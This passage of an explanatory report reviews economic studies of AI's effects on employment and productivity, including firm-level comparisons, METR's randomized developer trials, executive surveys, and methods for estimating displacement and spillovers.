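*How Does AI Change Labor Demand?* (Chandar and Klein Teeselink, 2026) compares the foreign affiliates of companies that adopted AI with similar affiliates of other companies, using 1.25 billion job advertisements and 154 million employment records from 41 countries. A Polish subsidiary's prospects probably have little influence on whether its American parent adopts AI, so selection should be less of a problem than when a company decides for itself.

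After the parent adopted AI, junior workers made up a smaller share of the affiliate's employees. This drop resembles the decline in young workers that other studies have found, but it came mostly from growth in senior employment, not a fall in junior employment. Total employment may have grown slightly.

The junior share of employment can fall because a firm adds senior employees or because it loses junior ones, and the share alone doesn't show which happened. If an affiliate with 40 junior and 60 senior employees hires six more senior people, its junior share falls from 40% to 37.7%. If it loses three or four junior people instead, the share falls by about the same amount. In the first case nobody has lost a job, although juniors may still have missed out on some of the growth.

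Using foreign affiliates doesn't remove every influence of the parent company. A parent that adopts AI may also be reorganizing its operations or moving senior work abroad, and either would change employment at the affiliate. Chandar and Klein Teeselink also infer adoption from advertisements for jobs that involve using generative AI. Companies publish these only when they are recruiting, so this measure can miss companies that adopt AI and stop hiring.

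### Chatbots in Danish workplaces

Humlum and Vestergaard also studied Denmark, using wage records that cover the same employers as the central bank's, but found no effect on employment. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accounting, software development and clerical work. They compared workers who used chatbots with those who didn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that didn't.

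Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than similar non-users in the same occupation, but the whole gap existed before ChatGPT's release and did not widen afterwards. A study with data from a single year might have interpreted the gap as a benefit of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out average effects on earnings and hours of more than 2% in either direction after two years, for both workers and workplaces. The result is the same for daily users and for people who say they save more than an hour a day.

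The study did find that chatbot users were more likely to have changed occupation. By December 2024, users were working more hours in their newest occupation than non-users, a difference of about 4% of a full-time job. The two groups hadn't differed in this way before ChatGPT. Chatbots may help people enter unfamiliar work, or people who have just changed occupation may have more use for a chatbot.

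Young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but it fell no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that employers adopt AI and then need fewer beginners. It doesn't rule out an effect on hiring at firms that were only preparing for AI.

The comparison workplaces weren't free of AI either. Among workers whose employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% had used one at work and 7% used one daily. Where employers encouraged chatbots, provided a company version and trained people to use it, the figures were 93% and 28%. If the effect on employment were proportional to daily use, comparing these two groups would capture only three quarters of it:

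(28 − 7) / 28 = 75%

This would make a true effect of 2% look like 1.5%, so it can't explain the 6% decline the central bank found over the same two years.

### Companies that spend heavily on AI

The Ramp study has the most positive result for employment. Kharazian and colleagues date adoption from the first of three consecutive months in which a company spends at least $100 on AI products. They divide adopters by AI spending per employee over those months. The top third, whose spending averaged about $34 per employee a month, had 10.2% more employees over the following two years than the baseline implied, and 12.0% more entry-level employees. Total employment at the other two thirds changed by a statistically insignificant −0.6%.

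Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, which processes companies' payments to AI vendors and therefore has a commercial interest in AI spending. The third works for Revelio Labs, which supplied the employment data. The researchers nevertheless use companies that adopted AI later, with similar spending per employee, as the baseline. Comparing adopters with companies that never adopted would have given the largest effect, but adopters were already growing faster than those companies.

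Later adopters are a better baseline, but the timing of adoption can still bias the comparison. A startup that has just raised money from investors may hire people and subscribe to AI tools in the same month. If its baseline is a similar startup that raises money a year later, the difference in hiring can look like an effect of AI. There are signs of this problem among heavy spenders, for whom 3 of the 11 monthly estimates before adoption differ significantly from zero. By chance alone, about one in 20 would.

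The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. The gap for heavy spenders reaches about 32% after 18 months and 57% after 24, although few companies remain in the data that long after adoption. Spending $34 a month per employee comes to about $400 a year, at companies where the average salary is about $126,000. Heavy spending on AI seems more likely to be a sign that a company is about to grow than the cause of that growth, although cheap tools can be very useful.

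The 10.2% also describes a small part of the workforce. The 1,664 heavy spenders had an average of 27 employees before adoption, or about 44,000 in total. The 3,969 lighter spenders averaged 193, or about 768,000. Applying each group's estimate to its employees gives:

0.055 × 10.2% + 0.945 × (−0.6%) ≈ 0%

The increase at small companies that spend heavily is therefore compatible with no change in total employment across all the adopters.

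### Why the results disagree

The studies define adoption differently and use different baselines:

| Study | Evidence of adoption | Baseline | Result for adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonin and colleagues | Official survey of firms | Own 2021–2022 path, relative to non-adopters | Employment 11% lower by late 2025 |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Survey of workers | Workplaces that don't encourage chatbots | No change by late 2024 |
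| Rice and Guerrini | Earnings calls | Matched companies | Growth 0.7 points a year lower since ChatGPT |
| Chandar and Klein Teeselink | Job advertisements | Affiliates of other companies | More senior employees |
| Kharazian and colleagues | Payments for AI | Later adopters | 10% more employees at heavy spenders, no change at others |
| Raymond and Dillon | Copilot licenses | Companies awaiting a contract review | Less technical hiring, no change in technical headcount |

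How researchers measure adoption can change the sign of the result. Rebuilding a billing department around AI is a different kind of adoption from having employees who ask a chatbot to edit their emails. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) find that employment tends to be lower at US firms that have put AI into their business functions or invested in it for their operations. Once they account for this, workers' use of AI for individual tasks has no such association. This could explain part of the disagreement in Denmark, because the central bank surveys firms about AI, while Humlum and Vestergaard rely on workers' reports of whether their employer encourages chatbot use.

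Firms that change their hiring in anticipation of AI can also hide its effect on employment. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, who on average expect AI to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over the next three years. If firms that plan to adopt AI are already leaving vacancies unfilled, they make a poor baseline, because their employment is lower than it would be without AI. The difference between adopters and non-adopters then understates any job losses. Projecting adopters' employment from their own past trend has a similar problem if they started to hold back on hiring before 2023, because the projection is then too low.

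Raymond and Dillon could check whether companies changed when they bought Copilot because a contract review was coming. They found no sign of this form of anticipation. Among companies without Copilot, about 4% bought it each month as their review approached, and this share jumped only in the month of the review. In most other studies, researchers can't observe when a company started to plan for AI. An average expected cut of 0.7% is too small to hide a large effect, but some firms may expect much larger cuts.

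Firm size explains some of the differences. The average company in the Copilot study has about 8,000 employees, so a fall in technical hiring barely affects its total workforce. Large adopters in Denmark also continued on their earlier trend. But firm size doesn't explain why small adopters fell behind in Denmark and grew quickly in the Ramp data. The Danish survey covers ordinary firms throughout the economy, while many of Ramp's heavy spenders are young technology companies, so the two groups probably had very different prospects to begin with.

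The country matters less than it might seem. The two Danish studies have conflicting results, and Humlum and Vestergaard note that hiring and firing workers costs about as little in Denmark as in the United States, so employers there can respond to AI quickly.

The period covered is more important. Humlum and Vestergaard's data end in December 2024, when the central bank estimated a 6% decline, and the estimated decline almost doubled over the following year. AI was also changing from chatbots to agents. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures companies' exposure to agents by how closely their share prices track total weekly use of agents. In the six months after the release of Claude Code 2.0, a coding agent from Anthropic, growth in job advertisements was 4.7% lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The decline was mainly in jobs below senior level.

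This measures exposure, however, so it doesn't show that the companies were using agents. If investors expect agents to take a software company's customers, its share price will respond to news about agents, and the company may hire fewer people even if it uses no AI.

Later data should make slow effects easier to see, but fewer firms are left that don't use AI. In the Danish survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 15% in 2023 to 43% in 2025, and by September 2026 it was 59%, according to Danmarks Nationalbank's *AI og arbejdsmarkedet* (2026). Bonin and colleagues consider firms that still weren't using AI by 2025 too unusual to be a credible comparison group. Researchers can still compare heavy users with light users, but that measures the effect of using more AI rather than the effect of adopting it.

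## Experiments and surveys about work without AI

Companies choose AI for reasons that researchers mostly can't observe, but in a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who may use AI, or on which tasks. Random assignment is unrelated to a worker's skill or a task's difficulty, so with enough assignments, the two groups of tasks would take the same average time if nobody used AI. The average time for the group without AI is then the no-AI baseline, and it doesn't rely on parallel trends or on finding good matches.

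Some early trials used short programming exercises. In one, described in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), freelancers wrote a very basic web server 56% faster with GitHub Copilot (95% range 21% to 89%). This task probably resembles a lot of the model's training data.

Other trials took place at companies during ordinary work. One covered 4,867 developers at three large firms and found an average gain of 26%, mostly among junior staff, according to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026). But *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) notes that some field trials found more merged pull requests and others found no significant change. Pull requests are an unreliable measure of output because developers who use AI may split the same work into more of them.

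### The trial in which AI slowed developers down

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, combined real work with tasks that AI couldn't redefine. They ran the trial for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems. The 16 participants were experienced programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long they would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin flip determine whether the developer could use AI on each task. The outcome was:

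change in time = average time with AI allowed / average time without AI − 1

Across 246 tasks, allowing developers to use AI increased the time they took by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had reduced it by 20%.

The 19% slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, because the developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current models, on code they already knew very well. Their mistaken beliefs are still relevant because surveys about AI rely on people's own estimates. The developers overestimated AI's benefit by almost 40 percentage points, whereas the freelancers in the Copilot trial underestimated it, guessing about 35% when the measured gain was 56%. Because people err in both directions, researchers can't correct survey answers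 by subtracting a standard amount.

### Developers who didn't want to work without AI

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when many developers had started using coding agents. METR (2026) published the results in February, based on 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
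| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. The change from +19% to −18% is larger than chance would usually produce if the two estimates are independent, although the first figure includes six developers who didn't return. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

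The main reason is that developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30 to 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to risk having to work without AI.

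The coin flip still produces a fair comparison for the tasks that developers submit. But those are disproportionately the tasks where they expect AI to help least, so the result understates the speedup across all their work. Suppose a developer has ten tasks:

| | Number of tasks | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | 8 | 5 | 4.8 |
| Tasks that suit agents | 2 | 10 | 2 |

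All ten tasks would take 60 hours without AI and 42.4 hours with it, a reduction of 29%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks to the experiment, the measured reduction is 4%. Recruiting thousands of developers who behave the same way would make the 4% estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 29%.

Unfinished tasks cause a similar error. Some developers were less likely to complete tasks they had to do without AI, and one completed none of them. If the developer in the example submits all ten tasks but abandons the two long ones whenever AI is not allowed, the average time for completed tasks without AI falls from 6 hours to 5. The average with AI is 4.24 hours, so AI appears to reduce the time by 15%.

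METR therefore considers its estimates a probable lower bound on the speedup. Only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers probably include those who use AI most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the experiment and supports this explanation. It estimates a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected to finish much faster with AI. Developers seem able to predict somewhat where AI helps, even if they estimate poorly how much it helps. The reanalysis can't estimate the effect on tasks that nobody submitted.

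### What METR's alternatives give up

One of METR's six proposals for continuing the research is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people accept working without AI. But a short trial can't show how people reorganize their work over several months, and the cost rises as AI improves. At METR's original rate, a task that takes 20 hours without AI costs $3,000, compared with $300 if AI reduces it to two hours.

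Researchers could also randomize developers instead of tasks, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but AI enthusiasts would be even less likely to join. The estimates would be noisier because they would compare different people instead of tasks done by the same person.

Giving everyone the same task prevents participants from choosing only tasks they are happy to do without AI. But the result may not apply to work developers would choose for themselves, and it leaves out any benefit from choosing different work once AI is available.

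METR's other three proposals don't require a randomized no-AI group. Records of how developers use AI cover far more work than a trial can, but heavy users differ from light users in ways unrelated to AI. Questionnaires are cheap to run but depend on people's guesses. Evaluations test what AI agents can do on their own. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving fast but becoming harder to measure. Even accurate scores wouldn't show how much time a developer saves, because the developer still has to explain the task, check the result and deal with the failures.

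### Using an older model as the baseline

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published in November 2026, piloted the fixed-task design but had no group working without AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

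This design should make recruitment easier, since nobody has to give up AI, but it measures progress between models. The full effect of Fable 5 on the same task would be:

speedup over no AI = 1.8 × speedup of Opus 4.6 over no AI

If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, Fable 5 makes them 2.7 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 didn't help at all, Fable 5 makes them 1.8 times as fast. The pilot can't distinguish between these cases. Its result also may not apply to ordinary work, since *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) found no such gain from models with better benchmark scores.

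METR has also used past progress as a baseline. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 times if METR includes other companies' models.

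METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without it. Outsiders can't check this baseline, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Asking executives to imagine the baseline

Surveys ask people to imagine working without AI, which avoids having to persuade them to do it. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia how AI had affected the number of people their firms employed over the previous three years. More than 90% reported no effect, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee, a measure of productivity.

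The researchers convert the answers into averages by counting a "small" effect, meaning less than 5%, as 2.5% and a "large" one as 7.5%. The average effect on employment is close to zero, ranging from −0.14% in Britain to +0.32% in Australia. The average effect on productivity is +0.29%. These averages could easily miss small effects, because an executive who thinks AI raised productivity by 0.3% may well answer "no impact". If all 89% who gave that answer had seen a 0.3% gain, the average would be about 0.56%, almost twice the published figure.

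Yotzov and colleagues show that executives in their surveys predict their own firms' sales and employment reasonably well a year ahead. That is a good reason to take their forecasts seriously, but it doesn't test their judgment about AI's past effects. Executives can compare a sales forecast with actual sales a year later, but they never find out what sales would have been without AI.

In a survey of about 3,000 Americans, employees predicted that AI would raise employment at their firms by 0.5% over the next three years, while US executives predicted a fall of 1.2%. Executives know more about hiring plans, and employees may know more about how they use AI, so neither group is an obvious authority on how the firm would do without AI.

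The US Census Bureau has surveyed far more businesses. Goldschlag reports that over 95% of firms said AI had not affected their employment, and that the rest split about evenly between increases and decreases. Bonney and colleagues report that about 117,000 businesses responded while the survey included detailed AI questions, a response rate of around 10%.

Total employment can change even when equal shares of firms report increases and decreases, because the Census questions are qualitative and the headline percentages count every firm equally. If two 10-person firms each add one employee and two 1,000-person firms each cut 50, the answers are evenly split but total employment falls by 98.

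Weighting also makes it hard to compare the two surveys. The Federal Reserve (2026) lists adoption rates of 18% in the Census survey and 78% among US firms in the executive survey, but the second figure gives more weight to firms with more employees. The executive survey also counts technologies such as robotics and autonomous vehicles. Still, few firms in either survey have noticed an effect on employment, which is some evidence against large cuts so far at the firms that responded.

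Reduced hiring is harder to notice than layoffs. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment said about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. A manager can remember dismissing ten employees because of AI, but may not know how many vacancies the firm would have advertised without it.

### Why the question gets harder to answer

Goldschlag expects managers' answers about AI's effects to become less reliable the longer firms use it. Soon after adoption, a manager can compare current work with a recent period without AI. Later, the firm may have bought other software, reorganized departments and added new products. If it then hires 20 people, the manager has to decide whether AI caused the hiring, whether the other investments did, and whether the firm would have made those investments without AI. Eventually, some managers will have no experience of doing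 the job without AI.

Goldschlag nevertheless suggests adding questions about AI to the US government's monthly survey of job openings, hires and separations. Employers could report how many hires and separations were due to AI, and the answers might be useful for a few years even if they later become meaningless.

Individual workers have the same difficulty. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, asking in several ways how much AI had increased the value of their work. One question was how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to replace them. The median answers implied that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.4 to 2.

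These answers may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the overestimates in its first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures. METR could examine public work by two of them and concluded that both were overstating the value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the respondents may have had unusually strong views about AI.

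### Why saving time isn't the same as producing more

The same workers said that AI made them three times as fast, a larger gain than they reported in the value of their work. According to METR (2026), the two gains can differ even if everyone answers accurately, because people do more of the tasks that AI speeds up. The tasks they do today therefore differ from those they would have done without AI.

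In METR's example, an engineer divides an eight-hour day equally between writing documents and writing pull requests. A document takes an hour with or without AI. The value of a day's work is √(documents × pull requests), so the engineer benefits from doing some of each. METR calculates AI's effect in three ways, for a case where pull requests go from one hour to half an hour and a case where they go from five hours to one:

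| | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Speedup on the old mix of tasks | +33% | +67% |
| Gain in value | +41% | +124% |
| Speedup on the new mix of tasks | +50% | +200% |

In the first case, the engineer used to produce four documents and four pull requests a day and now produces four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, the old work would take six hours instead of eight, a 33% speedup. The new work takes eight hours but would have taken 12 without AI, a 50% speedup. Value rises 41%, from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.7. The gain in value falls between the two time measures as long as people choose their tasks well and know how much AI helps with each.

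Asking how long today's work would have taken without AI gives the highest of the three figures. Suppose someone spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week using AI to build a website that would have taken 120 hours by hand. The week's work would have taken 156 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.9 times, even if the website has little value. For a similar reason, the research group Epoch AI treats its estimates of the engineering time that coding agents save as upper bounds, since engineers without AI would have built less or built something different.

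Time measures can also miss changes in quality. Some developers in METR's second experiment said AI affected the quality of their code or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a study of 59 computer science students, found that coding agents made them more productive at first but left them with a poorer understanding of their code, which made it harder to extend. A trial that stops when the first version works would count the time saved but miss the later difficulty of extending the code.

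Quality also matters when researchers count output instead of time. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents at least doubled each researcher's effective output, but only by assuming that a line of code is as useful and concise as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the modeling assumptions and the conclusion.

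Even if the work is equally good, the employer gains output only if employees use the saved time productively. Goldschlag cites a late-2024 survey in which workers' reported savings amounted to 1.4% of all work hours, or about 34 minutes in a 40-hour week. If they spend half that time on equally productive work and the rest on longer breaks, output rises by about 0.7%. The gain may be smaller if the extra work has to wait for someone else to review it, as often happens in software companies.

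AI's benefits can also take time to appear in revenue. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) think such a delay probably explains what they call a productivity paradox, which they found in a survey of 734 executives. If a company uses the time AI saves to develop a new product, it may not have that product to sell for a year, so workers can report large time savings while sales per employee stay the same.

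## Adjusting for displacement and other spillovers

Even a perfect trial measures AI's effect only on the people or firms that take part. A law firm that uses AI to draft contracts faster may win clients from competitors, and the paralegals it no longer hires may find jobs elsewhere. An estimate for the whole economy has to include both changes, which economists call displacement even though they bias comparisons in opposite directions.

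Displacement of sales, or business stealing, occurs when a firm that adopts AI takes clients from its rivals. Comparing the firm with those rivals counts each of these clients twice, once as the adopter's gain and once as a rival's loss, which overstates AI's benefit to business. Workers are displaced when people who would have worked in an occupation exposed to AI work in another one instead. Comparing employment in the two occupations also counts each of these people twice, making AI look worse for employment than it is.

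Other spillovers raise output and employment at firms that never use AI. If AI makes legal work cheaper, clients can spend the savings on other things. AI can also create new tasks, such as checking what a model has written, and some of them go to new companies.

### The part that comparisons cancel out

A simple formula separates AI's direct effect from its spillovers:

outcome = b × own exposure + g × average exposure + other factors

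Here b is the effect of a unit's own exposure, and g is the effect that exposure across the whole economy has on every unit, exposed or not. Averaging over all units gives:

average outcome = (b + g) × average exposure + average of other factors

Subtracting the second line from the first gives the gap that researchers see when they compare units:

outcome − average outcome = b × (own exposure − average exposure) + differences in other factors

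The spillover term, g × average exposure, disappears because average exposure on any given date is the same for every unit. A regression's constant or month effects absorb the term, which makes it the missing intercept. Comparing more units makes the estimate of b more precise but adds no information about g.

The invented example at the start of this report fits the formula. AI reduced exposed jobs by 5 and raised other jobs by 2, so the comparison gave b = −7. Half of the jobs had an exposure of 1 and the rest had 0, so average exposure was 0.5. The spillover of +2 implies g = 2 / 0.5 = +4, so b + g = −3. If the other group also became fully exposed and the formula still held, each group of 100 jobs would lose 3.

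The total depends as much on g as on b. In the following cases, average exposure is 0.4 and b is always −10%:

| g | Fully exposed occupation | Unexposed occupation | All employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5% | −12% | −2% | −6% |
| 0 | −10% | 0 | −4% |
| +5% | −8% | +2% | −2% |
| +10% | −6% | +4% | 0 |
| +15% | −4% | +6% | +2% |

A researcher comparing the two occupations finds a 10% gap in every row. The signs are often reversed for firms. If adopting AI raises a firm's sales by 10% relative to its rivals but g is −10%, AI has only moved sales from some firms to others.

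To estimate g from data, researchers need several separate economies with different levels of average exposure. Local labor markets are the closest substitute, because most people look for work near where they live.

### Offering help to different shares of job seekers

The clearest example comes from outside AI. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012) studied a French program in which private agencies helped young graduates find jobs after at least six months of looking. If the agencies only helped their clients get jobs that other applicants would otherwise have taken, an ordinary trial would make the program look successful even if it created no jobs.

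The researchers therefore randomized twice. They first assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of eligible job seekers who would be offered help: 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Then they drew the individuals at random. Areas with a share of 0% show what would have happened without the program, because nobody there was competing with its clients. The effects after eight months, for people who were not working at the start, were as follows, in percentage points:

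| | Fixed-term job of six months or more | Any long-term job |
|---|---|---|
| Offered help, compared with others in the same areas | +2.3 | +2.5 |
| Not offered help, compared with areas without the program | −1.3 (not significant) | −2.1 (marginally significant) |
| Offered help, compared with areas without the program | +1.0 (not significant) | +0.4 (not significant) |

An ordinary trial would have reported only the first row. For long-term jobs, more than four-fifths of that gain came from the comparison group doing worse. In an area where half of the eligible job seekers were offered help, the estimates imply that the average one became slightly less likely to find a long-term job:

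½ × 0.4 + ½ × (−2.1) ≈ −0.9 points

This figure is too imprecise to show that the program destroyed jobs, but Crépon and colleagues conclude that it created very few for its cost. J-PAL, a research network that runs randomized trials, reports in its summary *Counseling and Job Placement for Young Graduate Job Seekers in France* that even the gains of those offered help had disappeared after a year.

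Displacement was larger where jobs were scarce. J-PAL reports that in the most competitive markets, graduates who weren't offered the program were 7.7 percentage points less likely to have a job than graduates in areas without it. If AI follows the same pattern, g varies with the job market. Programmers who lose their jobs in a boom may displace few other applicants, while in a slump each of them may take a job that someone else would have had.

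Displacement should also have grown with the share of eligible graduates offered help, but the experiment couldn't detect this. Eligible graduates made up only 19% of young job seekers, so the proportion of all young job seekers offered help was just 9.5 points higher in areas with a 75% share than in areas with a 25% share. Only 43% of the unemployed people offered a place enrolled, so the proportion who got help differed by about 4 points. That is too little variation to measure how spillovers change with the share offered help, even across 235 markets.

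A government could test AI in the same way by subsidizing it for a different share of firms in each town. This would work best for businesses with local customers, such as dentists and estate agents. A software company sells to the whole country, so most of the rivals it takes sales from would be in other towns, and the experiment would miss their losses.

### Counting the losses of rivals

Another approach is to measure what happens to competitors. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturing firms that started using robots grew, while their competitors shrank. Only 598 of 55,390 firms started using robots between 2010 and 2015, but they accounted for 20% of manufacturing employment.

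MIT News reports that hours worked rose by 10.9% at firms that adopted robots, but that an increase of 20 percentage points in robot use led to a 3.2% fall in employment across an industry. If the 10.9% is growth relative to other firms, which is what regressions of this kind usually estimate, the formula gives the size of the spillover. Average exposure is 0.20, so:

(b + g) × 0.20 = −3.2%, so b + g = −16%

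g = −16% − 10.9% ≈ −27%

If hours and employment are treated as interchangeable, robots raised employment by about 5.5% at the firms that adopted them and lowered it by 5.4% at other firms, which employed four times as many people. A researcher who compared adopters with other firms would have concluded that robots create jobs, even though total employment fell.

The same could be true of companies that grew after adopting AI. The study of Ramp's customers found that heavy spenders on AI grew faster, but it did not measure what happened to their competitors. The Danish central bank compared adopters with other firms in the same industry. If adopters took customers from those firms, their rivals' losses would make the adopters' own decline look smaller.

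An industry total also differs from the economy-wide effect, because it leaves out other industries. Carmakers that adopt robots may buy more steel, and drivers who pay less for a car may eat out more often. Both changes would create jobs outside the industry, so the French estimate of −3.2% omits part of g. It also omits foreign companies that lost sales to French ones. This omission doesn't matter for French employment, but it would for an estimate of the effect on Europe.

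### Shifts between tasks, jobs and firms

Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, break the effect of AI on jobs at listed US companies into three parts. They used language models to search online résumés for employees who build AI applications and to extract what each application does. Then they compared these descriptions with lists of each occupation's tasks. For example, an application that forecasts fraud in car loans resembles some of a credit analyst's work. The data run from 2014 to 2023, so they mostly cover AI from before ChatGPT.

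The study separates how much AI affects an occupation's tasks on average from how concentrated the effect is in a few of them. A customer service chatbot can take over most of what some agents do. A program that files expense reports takes over one small task, and the employee can spend the time on others. The estimated effects of an increase of one standard deviation over the following five years were:

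| | Effect |
|---|---|
| Average exposure of an occupation's tasks | Share of the company's employment falls by about 14.5% |
| Concentration of exposure in a few tasks | Share of the company's employment rises by about 7.5% |
| Company's use of AI | Company's total employment grows by 6.8 percentage points more |

To deal with selection, Hampole and colleagues use an instrument based on where each company recruited in 2005–2009. Some universities later produced many more AI specialists than others, which made AI cheaper to adopt for companies that already hired their graduates. The findings hold when the researchers drop the 50 universities that produced the most AI workers, so the prestige of places like Stanford and MIT doesn't seem to explain the results.

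Companies' highly paid occupations are the most exposed to AI. The direct losses reduced employment at the 90th percentile of pay by about 3.1% relative to the lowest-paid jobs in the same company. But companies that use AI also grew faster, and after adding that growth, employment in the most exposed jobs rose slightly. A study that only compared jobs within companies would miss the effect of that growth.

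Hampole and colleagues describe the overall effect on employment as modest, but their estimates are also missing the intercept, so the gains and losses across occupations add up to zero by construction. For example, they report a 4.6% decline for food preparation workers relative to other occupations, although AI could do few of their tasks. Their employers rarely used AI and so grew more slowly than companies that did. This doesn't mean there were fewer food preparation workers than there would have been without AI.

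The growth of AI-using companies is also the part of the total most likely to involve business stealing. The estimates don't show whether these companies took sales from each other or from unlisted firms, as French robot adopters apparently did from their rivals, or grew by selling cheaper products to new customers. In the first case, adding their growth to the total counts jobs that AI only moved from one company to another, while in the second the jobs are a real gain.

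### From occupations and firms to whole local economies

Comparing whole local labor markets removes much of the double counting. Someone who loses a factory job and finds one in a nearby shop still counts as employed in the local total. If a shop closes because laid-off factory workers spend less, the total includes those job losses.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, set the pattern for this research. They divided the United States into commuting zones, which are groups of counties where people both live and work, and measured each zone's exposure to industrial robots:

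exposure = sum over industries of (share of local employment × national advance in robot use)

A town with car plants has high exposure to robots, while a town with hospitals has low exposure. To exclude problems specific to American industries, the researchers used data on advances in robot use from European countries that were ahead of the United States. Exposed zones had not followed a different path from other zones between 1970 and 1990.

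Between 1990 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per thousand workers. An average zone's employment fell by 0.39% of its population relative to a zone with no exposure, and its wages fell by 0.77%. That is about six jobs per robot. But the missing intercept is still missing, because robots in Detroit can also affect people in Miami. Cars become cheaper everywhere, and shareholders all over the country receive the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo calculated these effects with a model of trade between zones, and the losses shrank by almost half:

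| One more robot per thousand workers | Local estimate | National estimate with modeled spillovers |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, in percentage points of the population | −0.39 | −0.20 |
| Wages | −0.77% | −0.42% |
| Jobs lost per robot | about 6 | about 3.3 |

*The Labor Market Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Huang, 2025) applies the same design to AI. It covers 722 commuting zones from 2010 to 2021 and defines AI as machine learning, machine vision, language processing, voice recognition and self-guided vehicles. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure lowered the employed share of the working-age population by 0.98 percentage points and average yearly wages by 2.3%. Exposure does not predict employment changes between 1980 and 2010, and the results are similar if the period ends in 2019, before the pandemic.

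Bonfiglioli et al. (2024) also found that employment fell in US commuting zones with more exposure to AI, measured by the growth of AI-related professions. Huang found the largest losses in low-skill services, followed by manufacturing, and Bonfiglioli et al. found that AI's effect came more through services than manufacturing.

In China, by contrast, Fang, Lin and Liu (2026), in *AI and Labor Market Outcomes*, found that an additional 1,000 job advertisements for AI work in a city was associated with wages 0.2 to 0.3% higher. But cities where companies develop AI may be booming for other reasons, and employers there have to compete for AI specialists. The result is therefore weak evidence about cities whose companies buy AI from elsewhere.

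Larger areas would capture more of the spillovers but leave fewer areas to compare, and treating the whole country as a single area would leave no comparison. Huang's main employment coefficient is −7.5, with a standard error of 3.1. Suppose a researcher combined the 722 zones into the 48 mainland states, and that zones in the same state were no more alike than zones in different states. The standard error would grow by a factor of √(722/48) ≈ 3.9, to about 12, and the same coefficient would be statistically indistinguishable from zero.

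### What a model has to assume

To get a national effect from local estimates, a model needs to know how people respond to lower prices and higher incomes. An invented example shows how much this matters. AI reduces the labor needed for each insurance policy by 20%, and insurers cut their prices by 10%. The change in employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage rise in sales for each 1% cut in price:

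employment relative to before = 0.8 × 0.9^(−elasticity)

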